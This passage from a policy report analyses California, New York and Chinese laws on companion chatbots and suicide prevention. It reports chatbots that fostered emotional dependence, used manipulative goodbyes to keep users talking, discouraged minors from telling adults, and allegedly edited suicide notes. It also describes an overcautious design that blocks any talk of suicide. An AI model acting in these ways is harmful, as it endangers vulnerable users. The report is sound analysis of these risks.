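| Refer users who express suicidal ideation to a crisis service | Everyone | None directly |
| Publish details of the protocol | Everyone | None directly |
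| Remind users every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Known minors | Invitations to return, weakly |
| Report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 1, 2027 | Everyone | None directly |

The law doesn't mention method information or suicide notes, but both naturally fit the description "suicide content". It makes no exception for fiction or the user's own writing, though a company might argue that a note is one or the other.

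SB 243 barely restricts invitations to return. It doesn't prevent a companion chatbot from telling an adult that it will be lonely without them. Minors get the break reminders only if the company knows their age. Raine was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, and even one unbroken session of that length would have triggered only one reminder.

The law requires companies to maintain a protocol for suicide content, which is easier than preventing every harmful reply. OpenAI already had classifiers and crisis referrals when Raine died. A company in that position could argue that it had complied with the law but its protocol had failed.

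Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. The minimum would be $1,000 if the lack of a protocol counted once, but it could reach $377,000 for 377 messages like the ones OpenAI's classifier flagged in Raine's account if each disclosure without a referral counted. Actual damages after a death would probably exceed both amounts, so the minimum matters more to users who survive.

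In their yearly reports, companies must give the number of crisis referral notices they issued and describe their protocols. The office will publish the data. An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Legislature's *SB 243*, instead asked how often companies had detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot had brought up suicide, and it required outside audits. Without the number of detections, nobody can tell whether 50,000 notices covered every disclosure or only a tenth of them. Losing the count of times a chatbot brought up suicide matters less, because it would have included both chatbots that asked users about suicide, as prevention guidance recommends, and chatbots that suggested it.

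### Adam's Law

Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Raine. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and OpenAI wrote to Newsom that the bill promotes a safe ChatGPT experience for teenagers aged 13 to 17. The company therefore seems to accept that the law covers ChatGPT.

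The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deals with invitations to return in detail. From July 1, 2027, companies that admit users under 18 must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- suggesting that a child needs to return frequently, or discouraging breaks;
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support;
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
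- expressing romantic interest;
- discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern.

Much of this list matches what the families of Setzer and Raine allege. A child who suffers actual harm from such replies can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Judge Conway did not let Garcia bring a product liability claim over the ideas the characters expressed. Under Adam's Law, a family could instead argue that the company had not taken reasonable measures to prevent the reply. The law gives no such protection to adults like Zane Shamblin, Alice Carrier and Sophie Rottenberg.

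The rules cover method information and suicide notes less fully. The new law targets replies that encourage or promote suicide, which may not include a factual answer about methods or an edited suicide note. SB 243's protocol still applies to both kinds of reply. Companies must also assess the risk of foreseeable physical harm to children before they launch or substantially change a chatbot, and that assessment should cover these replies.

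Under the final text, a company that determines that a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to connect with a crisis line. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the text doesn't require this if they choose the crisis line option. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours. The choice protects children whose parents are dangerous, but it also lets a company whose parental alerts don't work rely on the crisis line option instead. If a company knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable.

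Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that late amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue. The first independent audits are due by January 1, 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most makers of companion apps, judging by the auction price of Character.AI's app. In the Singapore tests, companions made far fewer crisis referrals than general-purpose chatbots, so the audits will start with the companies that need them less.

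Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties to users known to be minors, and it doesn't set a later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, so these duties, including the three-hour reminders, seem to lapse six months before the new protections for children begin.

### New York's narrower definition

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, two months before California's, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The main duty, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025), is to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation and refer the user to a crisis service. The section does not ban suicide content, so a chatbot that gave a helpline number and then edited a suicide note might comply.

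New York's definition of a companion is also narrower. New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers only systems meant to simulate a sustained relationship in all three of these ways: remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could plausibly claim that exclusion for ChatGPT, but this would be harder in California, where the law uses "only" instead of "primarily".

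The second condition gives companies an incentive to train their chatbots never to ask unprompted how a user feels, because they could then try to argue that the law doesn't cover them. But a helper who notices indirect signs of suicidal ideation should ask about them.

New York protects adults in one way California doesn't. Hunton Andrews Kurth notes that companies must tell every user, at the start and every three hours afterward, that they are not talking to a human. Users can't sue under the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025) directs the money to a suicide prevention fund.

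### China's rule on emotional dependence

China's rule on human-like AI services regulates the relationship between chatbot and user as well as the chatbot's replies. Five government agencies issued it on April 10, 2026, and it took effect on July 15. The law firm City-Yuwa's translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives the full text. The rule applies to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. It excludes study aids and work assistants that don't.

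China's rule bars companies from encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide. It also bars them from indulging users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and this protection covers adults too. Another article addresses the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues measured. It requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids prolonging the conversation to keep them there. The rule doesn't mention suicide notes or spell out method information. It deals most thoroughly with pressure on users to keep talking, which SB 243 neglects.

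Users must give a guardian's or emergency contact's details when they register. If a user clearly shows that their life is in danger, for instance by attempting suicide, the company must intervene and promptly notify that contact. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is similar, but naming someone is optional. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’* reports that the December 2025 draft would have required human intervention in cases of distress. The final text requires intervention, but not necessarily by a person.

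China's fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. New York could seek that much for two days of violations. But Chinese regulators can also suspend a service, and app stores must check its safety filings before listing it.

According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, China's two biggest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their custom personas around the rule's deadline after ten days' notice. Some users who had modelled a persona on a dead relative mourned a second time. Doubao's owner directed its users to a separate companion app, where it was largely up to users or their guardians to turn on the mode for minors. A rule against dependence can therefore cut off users who are already dependent, some of whom may be suicidal, while others move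 to another app.

### Other states and Washington

Oregon and Washington State have passed companion chatbot laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Just Security reports that the laws cover suicide and self-harm, and that they bar some manipulative tactics, such as acting abandoned, only when the user is a minor.

The federal government has done less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and limit companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages.

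In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they restrict free speech and burden trade between states. The law firm Nelson Mullins points out that the order lacks the force of an act of Congress, so the state laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

### Objections to mandated protocols

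A company could comply with SB 243's referral duty by placing the same helpline number under every sad message. Carrier probably wouldn't have changed her mind about crisis lines after seeing a number she had seen before. The yearly count of notices could also make such a company look diligent. Still, a minimum standard would improve the worst products. Months after SB 243 took effect, the companions in the Singapore tests still seldom made referrals. The simulated users were Singaporean, so the result doesn't show that anyone broke California's law.

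Age checks raise a privacy problem, because a user may have to identify themselves before confiding in a chatbot. Adam's Law reduces this by letting companies rely on an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store, or skip the check and protect every user as a child. Under the second option, everyone would start with a limit of one hour per session and two hours a day. The company could lift the limit only for users it knew were adults, so heavy users would probably end up proving their age anyway.

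A court challenge would most likely be based on free speech. SB 243 restricts chatbots' output on a particular subject, and American courts are usually suspicious of such laws. Adam's Law goes further by discouraging chatbots from flattering users excessively or claiming to have emotions. Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Rules on session length, notifications and memory are probably safer than rules on what a chatbot may express, because they look more like ordinary product regulation. A requirement to show a helpline number is also easier to defend than a ban on a subject, because it only adds factual information.

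The most serious objection to the rules, from the standpoint of suicidal users, is that they may lead companies to make chatbots avoid the subject of suicide. SB 243 requires companies to report their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". A cautious lawyer could read this as an instruction to block the conversation and show a crisis line number. The law doesn't require that, and Anthropic's protocol takes the opposite approach. But blocking costs less than training a model to ask good questions, and it leaves fewer chatbot replies that a plaintiff could quote in a lawsuit.

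Time limits could have a similar effect. Adam's Law sets a one-hour limit with no exception for a child in crisis, so a session could end just as a teenager was deciding whether to wake a parent. Lawmakers could fix this by letting the session continue until the child has reached someone.

A New York bill to protect minors is so broad that it could rule out good care. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which had reached its third reading in the Senate when it was last amended, would cover general assistants and prohibit replies that "facilitate" suicide. That verb fits method information and suicide notes better than anything in California's laws. But the bill would also bar unprompted questions about a child's emotions and the use of health information that the child disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. If a child told a chatbot about a suicide attempt on Monday morning, the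 chatbot could not use that information on Tuesday. California's Adam's Law avoids this mistake by turning off long-term memory for children by default but letting a chatbot keep what it needs for their safety.
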